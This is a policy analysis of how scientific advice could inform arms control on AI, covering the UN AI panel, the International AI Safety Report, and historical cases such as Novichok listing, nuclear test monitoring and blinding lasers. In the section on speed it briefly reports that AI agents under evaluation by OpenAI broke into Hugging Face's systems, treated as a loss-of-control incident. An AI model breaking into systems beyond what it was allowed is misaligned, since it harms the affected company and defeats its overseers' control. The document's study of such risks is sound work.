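The preliminary report's most concrete security findings are about hacking. An AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Automated tests had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known weakness, the best models of 2026 scored 83.1 per cent, up from 22.6 per cent a year earlier. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, although by its own figures the increase is at least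 1,300 per cent.

Much of this comes from Anthropic, which built the model, and from Mozilla, which used it on Firefox. Other programmers can check the flaws once a fix is out, so the source is no reason to doubt them. But the Panel could assess only what the companies had chosen to publish. It acknowledges that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers decide to share. The resolution doesn't entitle the Panel to demand anything from a company or a government. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had no obligation to tell it about their encryption findings later in the year.

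The report's conclusions about biology are less certain. It states that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The first claim is too strong for the evidence as a whole, since it fits the trial of on-screen biology tasks but not the laboratory trial. The second claim is a fair summary, and the extent of the risk is what a treaty's members most need to know. A panel that only reviews existing research can identify this gap but can't commission the trial that would fill it.

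The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to company pledges, and found that they rarely include any measurement of their real-world effects. The Panel doesn't connect this gap to arms control, but it means that a negotiator looking for a civilian rule to copy into an agreement would find many examples and little evidence of which ones work.

### Speed and audience

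The Panel is fast by UN standards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel published a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September, whereas the OPCW's group on AI took 20 months. In a United Nations press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel separates what the incident demonstrated from what more capable agents might do. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty about one as reassuring.

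One reason for the speed is that no government has to approve the subject or the text. The brief also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term that usually describes how states protect one another from attack. So the Panel can come close to military questions by studying a civilian accident, even if it can't take up those questions directly.

The Panel's audience is the weaker part of its design. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which lasts at most two days. In 2026 the Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the report came out, so delegations had little time to read it. The two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, can also answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year. Governments don't have to reply to the findings, and the resolution doesn't direct the findings to the First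 Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* covers many of the same topics as the UN panel but has a looser legal basis. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts, but the writers have the final say. Like the UN panel, they summarise research and do not recommend policies.

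No General Assembly resolution bars the International AI Safety Report from covering weapons, and it discusses chemical and biological weapons and hacking in some depth. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it includes a language model that could help a chemist but excludes the narrow software that steers a drone over its last few hundred metres. It also relies on published research and on information that companies and governments volunteer, although its secretariat sits inside Britain's AI Security Institute, close to people who test unreleased models.

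The two projects are not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel relies on the *Safety Report* for several of its main points, including the dilemma between acting early and waiting for evidence, and the dependence of safety testing on developers' goodwill. Diplomats therefore shouldn't count agreement between them as two separate opinions.

The Panel has stronger standing with governments than the *Safety Report* because every UN member could object to the Panel's creation and nominate candidates. The *Safety Report* began with a small group of invited countries, so a government outside that group can dismiss it more easily. However, the report does not need the Assembly to renew its mandate.

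### What the disarmament bodies produce

UN disarmament bodies can examine weapons, but most of what they write describes developments or collects opinions. For example, the Secretary-General sends the General Assembly a survey of science and technology under a resolution that India sponsors. It covers fields from AI to biology and space, along with the forums that deal with them. A small mission with one official for all of disarmament can use it to learn what is happening and where. But UN staff compile it mainly from public material, and it doesn't grade the strength of the evidence or rank the dangers, so the official can't use it to decide which meeting to attend.

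Guterres published a separate report on military AI in June 2025, after the Assembly had asked him to collect the views of governments and others. Those views make up most of the report, though he added his own observations and conclusions. Diplomats can use such a report to learn what governments think before a negotiation, but if 30 governments write that AI will speed up escalation, that doesn't establish whether they are right.

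UNIDIR comes closer to assessment. Its Science and Technology Watchtower follows new developments with help from networks of outside experts. Its researchers can write what they think without clearing it with governments, and they know the treaties, which most AI specialists don't. However, they have no special access to secret tests, UNIDIR depends heavily on voluntary funding, and no treaty meeting has to consider their findings. The Watchtower is well suited to noticing a technology early, but a delegation that wanted to know how far the technology had advanced would also need other sources.

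In 2022, the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons decided to set up a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 people, who serve in a personal capacity and report to the members' meetings. The group assesses evidence on subjects such as the size of nuclear arsenals and the effects of nuclear explosions on people and the environment. It has to work from open sources because none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, which hold the best information about their own arsenals, has joined the treaty. Those countries also have no duty to consider the group's findings.

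Even so, the group's advice had an effect outside the treaty. It recommended a new UN study of the consequences of nuclear war, and in December 2024 the Assembly set up a separate panel of 21 scientists to carry one out, with a report due in 2027. This is the closest precedent for a panel on military AI, because the subject is entirely military and the Assembly created the panel even though three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia, voted against it. The effects of nuclear war are easier to assess, though, because physicists and climate scientists can model smoke, fire and crop failure without knowing any country's war plans, while much of what matters about military AI is in code and test results that armies don't publish.

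### What states have asked for on military AI

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it now feared a move towards a global governance regime. The resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and asked the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, to write a factual summary of them for the First Committee.

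A more substantive resolution, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, drew more opposition. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it. Few people argue that a machine should decide on a nuclear strike, so new scientific findings would probably not have changed many of those votes.

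The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a smaller forum that the Netherlands and South Korea started, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 80 states attended, and 35 signed a declaration of principles. The United States and China did not sign. The principles include testing AI systems thoroughly and assessing their risks before use, but each state would do this for itself.

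Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the Geneva exchanges of 15–17 June the first gathering of this kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Officials and academics described systems already in use, including Maven, which American forces used to help identify targets during the air strikes on Iran from February to April 2026. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation.

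Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, and the meeting ended without consensus, though most participants thought further consultations would be useful. Nobody at such a meeting has to reconcile conflicting expert presentations, so if one speaker says that AI targeting reduces civilian deaths and another says that it increases them, a factual summary includes both claims.

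In the autumn, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands for the third year in a row, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), a South Korean government notice. The notice lists "structured dialogue" among its keywords, which suggests more talks rather than a panel of scientists. The separate talks on autonomous weapons have no scientific panel either. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes them as ending without a firm commitment. States had asked for views, exchanges and summaries, but by early December no request from them for a scientific body on military AI had come to light.

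### The climate panel as a model

People who propose a scientific body for AI often use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a starting point. In October 2023, for example, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent. Like the IPCC, the UN panel has a rule that its work should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

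The IPCC published its first report in 1990, when governments were preparing to negotiate on climate change and wanted a shared account of the science. States adopted the UN climate convention two years later. They have opened no negotiation on military AI as a whole, so a similar report would not have negotiators waiting to use it. The delegations drafting rules on autonomous weapons might be its most likely readers, but they could use only the part about those weapons.

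Government approval is the most disputed feature of these panels. IPCC scientists write the long chapters, and then government delegates go through the summary line by line until they all accept it. This makes the summary cautious and slow to produce, and it lets an oil exporter soften a sentence, but it also makes the result hard for any government to disown later. The UN panel on AI gave up that protection in return for speed and independence. The choice is harder for arms control, because a state that disowns a finding may also refuse to join the agreement built on it. One compromise would be to let governments comment publicly on a draft while the scientists decide the final text.

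The comparison between the IPCC and a panel on military AI is weakest on data. The IPCC uses temperature records, ice cores and satellite measurements that scientists in many countries share, so rival scientists can rerun the calculations. But companies own the test results of their AI models, and armies classify those of their weapons. A military AI panel that reviewed published research, as the IPCC does, would cover the least important systems in the most detail.

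The IPCC takes between five and seven years to complete a full assessment, which is far too slow for AI. The UN Panel avoids this problem by publishing a yearly report and short briefs. But the Panel does not yet state its confidence in each main finding, as the IPCC does. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it, so readers can't tell which points the members doubted.

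### Four options

In principle, the simplest change would be to widen the existing UN panel's mandate. In 2027 the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel, and it may then decide on the Panel's terms of reference. It could remove the restriction to non-military uses. Within days of the resolution, critics pointed out that this restriction excludes a field where reckless use of AI is especially likely. General-purpose models also don't come in separate civilian and military versions.

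France made a related argument when it called a Security Council briefing on advanced AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France said AI makes dual-use knowledge easier to obtain in cyber security, biology and chemistry. France used this argument to support putting AI on the Council's agenda, but it equally supports letting the Panel study the whole subject.

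The United States would almost certainly object. At the same briefing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, an American delegate said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent. Governments that accept a panel on AI in schools and hospitals might also stop cooperating if it examined their drones.

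Russia opposes binding rules on military AI, but in November 2026 it sponsored a draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The draft concerned non-military AI. It still passed in committee by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Some of the 57 may have opposed the sponsor or the wording rather than the Panel.

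The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting for Assembly recommendations on international peace and security, and a wider mandate might count as one. The Russian draft got 58 per cent of the votes for and against, while the 2025 resolution on military AI got 97 per cent. A proposal with broad sponsorship could therefore pass without US or Russian support if the many states that want the UN to discuss military AI also want scientists to study it, but nobody has tested this.

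Creating a separate panel on military AI would not require changing the existing one. The Assembly could choose people who know weapons, military operations and the laws of war, and it could act without the agreement of every major power, as it did when it created the panel on nuclear war. Supporters could also give the panel a narrow task, such as finding out how often people overrule the recommendations of targeting software. Without help from the United States, Russia, China or Israel, its members would have to rely on journalists, leaked documents, captured equipment and the testimony of soldiers. These sources can provide good evidence, as the reporting from Gaza and Ukraine shows, but the armies could dispute every finding while publishing nothing themselves. The panel would also cost money, and many UN members are currently reluctant to pay for new bodies.

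The third option is to extend the treaty boards, whose members know which steps usually hold up a weapons programme. Members of the OPCW's Board can judge whether software that plans a synthesis removes a real obstacle, which most AI researchers can't. The Board's reports go to an official who normally responds to them. But each board covers only the weapons in its own treaty. The same language model might face separate reviews for chemistry and biology, and none for hacking or targeting. The biological weapons board doesn't exist yet, and there is no treaty on AI in nuclear command under which a board could be set up.

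Relying on national institutes and academies is closest to current practice and best fits the American objections, since it creates no international authority. Institutes such as Britain's can test unreleased models and act within weeks. Academies can keep scientists in contact when their governments are on bad terms, as American and Soviet academies did through regular meetings on arms control during the 1980s. However, both institutes and academies are scarce. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A country without its own institute would have to trust another government's assessments.

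The options work better together. A national institute can produce evidence on what a model does, and the UN panel can compare results from several institutes for states without one. Both steps are possible now because measuring what a commercial model can do is civilian research. Treaty boards can then judge what the results mean for the weapons their treaties cover. None of these bodies would assess the effect on armies and crises, so states would need to widen the UN panel's mandate or create a new panel to do so.

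The table compares the existing bodies. None of them combines permission to study weapons, access to non-public evidence and an audience that has to respond to its findings.

| Body | Mandate | Military uses | Expertise | Closed evidence | Speed | Who must listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | Assembly resolution; reviews existing research | Excluded | AI and its social effects | No right to it | Yearly report; a brief in about two months | Nobody; presents to the Dialogue and the Assembly |
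| *International AI Safety Report* | Agreement among summit countries; reviews research | Partly covered, for general-purpose AI | AI safety, with some biology and cyber security | No right to it, but close to a testing institute | About yearly | Nobody |
| Secretary-General's survey | Assembly resolution; describes developments | Covered | UN disarmament staff | None | Regular reports to the Assembly | The Assembly receives it but need not act |
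| UNIDIR's Watchtower | Institute's own research | Covered | Arms control staff and outside networks | None | Flexible | Nobody |
| Nuclear ban treaty's group | Decision of the treaty's members; assesses evidence | Covered, for nuclear weapons | Nuclear science and policy | None from nuclear-armed states | Tied to members' meetings | Members, none of them nuclear-armed |
| Geneva exchanges on military AI | Assembly resolution; collects views | Covered | Diplomats and invited speakers | Only what states volunteer | One three-day meeting | The First Committee receives a summary |
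| OPCW's Board | The treaty itself; assesses evidence | Covered, for chemical weapons | Chemistry, with AI specialists when needed | Some, through the inspectorate | 20 months for AI | The Director-General, who normally replies |
| National AI institutes | National governments; run their own tests | Depends on the country | Strong on testing models | Often, if companies agree | Weeks | Their own government |

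## How scientific advice reaches an arms control decision

A scientific body finishes its work when it delivers its report, but limits on a weapon change only when governments act. Diplomats, officials and legislators, few of them scientists, handle the work in between. Advice usually passes through six steps and can stall at any of them.

| Step | Who acts | How advice can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | An official, a chair or a meeting of states | Nobody asks, or the question leaves out the matter in dispute |
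| Reporting | Scientists or government experts | They lack data, or one member blocks a finding |
| Responding | The official or chair who receives the report | The response comes late or commits nobody |
| Consulting capitals | Ministries, armed forces, industry | Ministries disagree, or a small country has nobody to study the report |
| Drafting a proposal | One or more states | No state sponsors one, or rivals put forward competing drafts |
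| Deciding | The treaty's members | One state objects under a consensus rule, or too few vote in favour |

Outsiders know least about what happens in capitals. A foreign ministry typically sends a report to the defence ministry, which checks whether a limit would affect its own programmes, and to officials who deal with industry. These exchanges are usually confidential, so other delegations hear only the resulting position and may never find out whether the science influenced it.

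Some reports stall because nobody agreed beforehand what they were for. *The role of scientific advice in multilateral disarmament* (Rios Rojas, 2024) suggests that members of the Biological Weapons Convention may need to settle why they want a scientific review, who it is for and how they will use the results. An OPCW working group on biological toxins had less of this problem because the Director-General gave it seven specific questions, including which toxins investigators most need to be able to analyse.

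### Nerve agents and the control lists

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed late in the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, described them in a 2008 book. The chemical treaty's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011, but the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) records that the Board had too little peer-reviewed information to make a technical assessment.

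The Board was right by ordinary scientific standards. The published chemical structures contradicted one another (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*), and nobody could independently confirm that any of them was a Soviet agent. But some governments apparently knew more than the Board did. German media reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and informed several allies. A leaked American cable from 2009 told diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's book. The advice stalled at the reporting step, at least partly because states withheld information.

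On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was highly likely to be implicated, which Russia denied. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples, and several laboratories independently confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. This gave the OPCW the kind of data that the Board had lacked.

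In April, Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead members to change the treaty's lists, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft such a change. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, notes that the countries making these calls had not fully appreciated that a change requires a formal proposal from a member. None came for six months. The rest of the route went as follows:

- **May to July 2018:** The Director-General asked the Board for advice on new nerve agents. The Board replied in two months, recommending that members consider whether to change the lists. Days earlier, the same chemical had poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died.
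- **October and November 2018:** The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed new entries for Schedule 1, the strictest list. Russia then submitted a rival package with five elements.
- **January and February 2019:** The Council approved the joint proposal by consensus, with Russia dissociating itself but not blocking the decision. It voted down the Russian package, largely because the Secretariat had found that one element did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1.
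- **April 2019:** Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, within the 90 days that the treaty allows. This sent both proposals to the full Conference.
- **November 2019:** Russia had by then modified its package, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus with one stroke of the gavel. The changes took effect in June 2020.

The technical evaluation affected the agreement, since Russia had to revise its package. The final deal also gave each side something. The Russian entries included carbamates, a different type of nerve agent, so Russia could support changing the lists without accepting blame for Salisbury.

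The attack produced both the missing data and the political pressure, so nobody can say whether the data alone would have moved states to act. If a government had given the Board a sample in 2012, member states might still have left the lists unchanged.

The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW identified a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not listed itself. The treaty's general ban still covered it. Kelle argues from this history that members should reaffirm the general ban, because the lists will keep falling behind new agents.

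### Advice that waited years

Other advice from the same Board had better data behind it but still went years without being adopted. Some toxic chemicals exist both as a free base and as a salt, and the two forms generally have similar toxicity. The treaty's lists mention the salts of some chemicals but not of others. In 1998 most of the Board's members recommended treating both forms alike. Government experts declined to support this in 2000 and again in 2004, and the Board repeated its advice in 2012.

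A 2011 Secretariat paper suggests why states hesitated. Covering all salts would have affected Schedule 3 most, because industry uses those chemicals widely, and many more companies might have had to declare their activities. The Board could establish that the two forms were equally poisonous, but governments also had to decide whether closing a gap that nobody was known to be exploiting justified the extra declarations.

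Scientific advice on sedatives and similar drugs eventually led to a decision. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the drugs. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagreed about whether the treaty's exemption for law enforcement covered such drugs.

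By 2012 the Board had answered the scientific part. It rejected the term "non-lethal" because the toxicity of any chemical depends on the dose. A drug can have a wide safety margin in a hospital, where an anaesthetist controls the dose for one patient, and a very narrow one as an aerosol. Suppose the fatal dose is ten times the dose that puts a person to sleep. If people near the air vents breathe in twenty times as much as people in the far corner, any release strong enough to sedate those in the corner will kill those near the vents. The Board also pointed out that people respond differently to the same dose, and that police who need hostage-takers to collapse quickly will tend to use more of the drug. It called its technical discussion "exhaustive" and said it might return to the subject if it received information about specific chemicals or delivery systems.

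Nine years later, in December 2021, the Conference adopted an understanding that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. Supporters had spent years gathering votes, while the central scientific argument had hardly changed. The treaty's voting rule made the decision possible because it doesn't count abstentions, so the 85 votes in favour were 89 per cent of those cast.

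### Monitoring nuclear tests and biological laboratories

Scientists can also do much of the technical work before governments are ready to negotiate. In 1963 states banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they disagreed about verification. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which would design an international network for detecting underground nuclear explosions.

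The group's question was narrow. It was to work out how countries could exchange seismic data and what a network could detect, but governments told it not to judge whether the network would be adequate for a treaty. The physics shows why they drew the line there. For explosions in hard rock at the main Soviet test site, seismologists use a formula that relates the magnitude *m* of the tremor to the explosive yield *Y* in kilotons:

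*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

A one-kiloton nuclear explosion registers at about magnitude 4.45, and a seismic network that reliably detects magnitude 4 would detect a test of about a quarter of a kiloton. But exploding the device in a large underground cavity could, in theory, weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. A one-kiloton test would then produce the same signal as a 0.014-kiloton test, about magnitude 3.1, and the network would miss it. Seismologists can estimate these thresholds, but whether a hidden one-kiloton test matters depends on what a rival could learn from it and how much risk a government will accept.

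The group then tested its design. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged seismic measurements for about two months. A second trial in 1991 added the full recordings, which let analysts in different countries check each other's results. A third trial began in 1995 and ran much like a permanent service. Soviet and American scientists worked on the system throughout the 1980s, when their governments were not negotiating a complete ban.

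A test ban became politically possible after the Cold War. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and negotiators in Geneva began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994. They had a working seismic system to build on, and other experts added sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles. In August 1996 India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its monitoring network operates anyway. In 2006, while still incomplete, the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than one kiloton.

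The experts who studied verification for the Biological Weapons Convention had a harder subject and much less time. A review conference set up their group in 1991 to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and considered 21 measures, from satellite images and declarations to interviews and sampling inside laboratories. They assessed what information each would provide, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and how it might affect commercial secrets. They concluded that no measure would be enough alone, but that some, especially in combination, were feasible and could increase confidence that states were complying.

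At a special conference in 1994, states agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and talks began in 1995. By 2001 the chair had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed within weeks. The United States argued that the text's measures would not catch a determined cheat and could expose companies' secrets and American work on defences against biological weapons.

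The experts had found that the measures could be useful. The American objection did not directly contradict this, because it concerned whether they would be useful enough to justify the cost. European governments acknowledged the same weaknesses but thought the protocol was better than nothing. The seismologists had also left governments to judge what was adequate, but they could show them years of test results. A few countries ran practice inspections of biological sites, but there was no international rehearsal on the scale of the seismic tests. One would have been difficult to arrange because inspectors have to enter a laboratory to see what work it does, whereas seismologists can detect an underground explosion from another country.

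### Eye injuries and beam weapons

The ban on blinding lasers began with a medical assessment of the injuries they cause. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s several were working on lasers to attack eyes or optical equipment. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC brought together laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and military experts. They found that a fairly small laser could burn the retina of someone a kilometre or more away, that doctors could not repair the damage, and that goggles protect only against the wavelengths an army expects.

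Some governments replied that blinding a soldier was kinder than killing him. The medical evidence could not disprove this, but it showed that many battlefield wounds heal at least partly, while a soldier blinded in both eyes would need lifelong support. Lasers might also blind large numbers who would otherwise have escaped injury.

States adopted the ban in October 1995, at the first review conference of the CCW. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are not using optical aids such as binoculars. It defines blindness by an ordinary clinical standard, vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 200. The ban does not cover accidental blinding by rangefinders and other permitted lasers, so armies could keep the equipment they valued most.

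In September, only weeks before the conference, the Pentagon gave negotiators an opening by announcing that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind. By then, campaigners had published details of American laser programmes, and a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale. American military planners may have worried as much about Chinese lasers blinding American pilots as about suffering in general. The doctors' work did not produce this change by itself, but it gave negotiators a ready definition of the harm.

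Scientific advice can also affect a national debate without treaty talks. In 1983 President Reagan proposed defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and his Strategic Defense Initiative funded research on lasers and particle beams. The American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, set up a study group and got access to secret research. Its report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, came out in April 1987 after a government security review that took about seven months.

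Part of the problem was that a laser beam spreads as it travels, to a width of roughly λ*R*/*D*, where λ is its wavelength, *R* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. Even with perfect optics, an infrared beam with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres from a ten-metre mirror would be about 80 centimetres wide after 3,000 kilometres. The laser would therefore need enormous power to damage a missile quickly. The physicists estimated that the leading chemical lasers needed at least a hundred times more power. They concluded that the country would need a decade or more of intensive research just to decide whether such weapons could work.

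Programme officials called this too pessimistic. Opponents in Congress now had a detailed assessment by physicists who had seen the secret data and so were hard to dismiss as uninformed. But before the report appeared, Congress had already been cutting the programme's budget requests, and Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped his demand that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles also limit the American programme. The report gave critics better arguments and probably made early deployment harder to defend, but its effect on arms control is much less certain.

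### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than they took to negotiate either the test ban or the blinding-laser protocol. Technical experts joined the discussions early. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before setting up the Group of Governmental Experts. Roboticists and computer scientists gave presentations, but government delegates wrote the conclusions.

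In 2023 states gave the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) its most specific task so far, which was to agree on elements of a possible "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that delegations revised from one session to the next. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) contains a provisional description of these weapons that is close to the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Agreeing on a description was progress, because earlier discussions had often stalled over what counted as autonomous.

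The group had more trouble with the properties that engineers would want to test. These are predictability (how well a user can foresee what the weapon will do), reliability (how consistently the weapon does it), explainability (whether anyone can work out why it chose a target) and traceability (whether investigators can reconstruct the events afterwards). Reaching Critical Will reports that at a consultation before the group's 2026 sessions, some participants complained that agreed language on three of these properties was missing and asked for it to be restored.

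The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticises the report for omitting all four terms and any reference to the design and development of the weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria gave a similar account at a preparatory meeting a week later, without naming anyone. It complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought in at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

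Some of the technical content survived. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and likely effects in different circumstances. A commander could hardly meet that requirement with an unpredictable weapon. But understanding is harder to test than reliability, for which an engineer could set a pass mark, and two governments could easily disagree about whether an operator had understood a weapon well enough.

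The group asked the November review conference to endorse these elements and decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold reports that seven countries had wanted to go faster, with 25 days and a draft protocol in 2027. The Associated Press quotes Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The conference adopted neither plan and gave only a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument.

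The consensus requirement is the most direct reason the talks produced no binding rule. Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 CCW members in favour of negotiations in September. Under the chemical treaty's two-thirds rule, those 70 would have won a vote if no more than 35 others had opposed them. In the CCW, either Russia or the United States could block them alone. The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm in war.

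That last claim is partly testable, but the group never organised a test. Engineers from several countries could give the same simulated scenes to human operators and to targeting software, then count how often each chose a civilian. They could also change the weather or the enemy's clothing to see how quickly performance fell. The seismologists ran similar trials because countries were willing to share earthquake recordings. Armies are much less willing to share targeting software, and results from a stand-in program might not apply to a real weapon. Even so, because the group spent a decade discussing the technology without any common data, each government could describe it as it liked.

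The subject was also much broader than blinding lasers. The same definition can cover a missile-defence gun on a ship and a drone that hunts people in a city. A government that wants to keep the gun has a reason to resist rules meant for the drone. Negotiators could have started with a narrower category, such as weapons that choose people as targets, though armed forces that want those weapons would have objected more strongly.

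States in favour of a ban could also negotiate outside the CCW. After its first review conference failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada and others negotiated a separate treaty banning them in 1997, and a similar group agreed a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Leaving the CCW avoids the veto but loses the countries whose weapons matter most. Russia has already called moving the autonomous weapons talks elsewhere "counterproductive".

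### What the successful cases share

People who study these cases often point to four conditions for success: a narrow question, data that all sides can use, a political opening and an event that forces a decision. A political opening here means that a state able to block or undermine an agreement becomes willing to accept one.

| Case | Narrow question | Shared data | Political opening | Triggering event | Result |
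|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test monitoring | Yes | Yes, after trials | Yes, from 1993 | No single event | Network built; treaty not in force |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes, mainly medical | Yes, in 1995 | No | Binding ban |
| Novichok agents | Yes | Only after the attack | Yes | Yes, Salisbury | Control lists changed |
| Aerosolised sedatives | Yes | Enough on dosage | No, but members could vote | Yes, 19 years earlier | Majority decision |
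| Salts of listed chemicals | Yes | Yes | No | No | No change by 2012 |
| Biological verification | Partly | Little | Yes, but closed by 2001 | Yes | Talks collapsed |
| Beam weapons | Yes | Yes, but partly secret | Not tested | No | Influenced a national debate |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Little | No | No single event | Talks continue |

All four cases that led to an international decision had narrow questions and usable data. The case of the salts also had both, but nothing changed, so they are not enough to produce a decision. They seem to help mainly by making it harder for a government to present a political objection as a technical one.

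A triggering event is a poor guide to whether states will agree on controls. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them on a large scale. The biological talks had strong triggers. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological weapons. These admissions showed that states had cheated but did not make cheating easier to detect.

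The claim that political openings are decisive risks being circular, because historians can always find an opening where talks succeeded. It is stronger when a state changed its position before the agreement and for other reasons, as the United States did when it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The vote on sedatives shows that states can do without an opening if their rules let them outvote opponents. India's objection to the test ban failed only because supporters took the text to a body that votes. The decision rule may therefore matter as much as any of the four conditions.

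Eight cases can't prove much more than this. The record also probably makes scientists look more influential than they were, because successful advice leaves behind treaties and memoirs, while reports that nobody acted on tend to be forgotten.

### Whether science leads or supplies reasons

Some participants and historians think scientific work leads states to decisions they would not otherwise have reached. Their best evidence is nuclear test monitoring. Seismologists had spent 18 years preparing when negotiations began, and negotiators completed the treaty in less than three years. Without the monitoring network, opponents could have asked for years of further study, and the political opportunity might have passed before they finished. Scientists also maintained contact between rival governments, and some later advised the negotiators.

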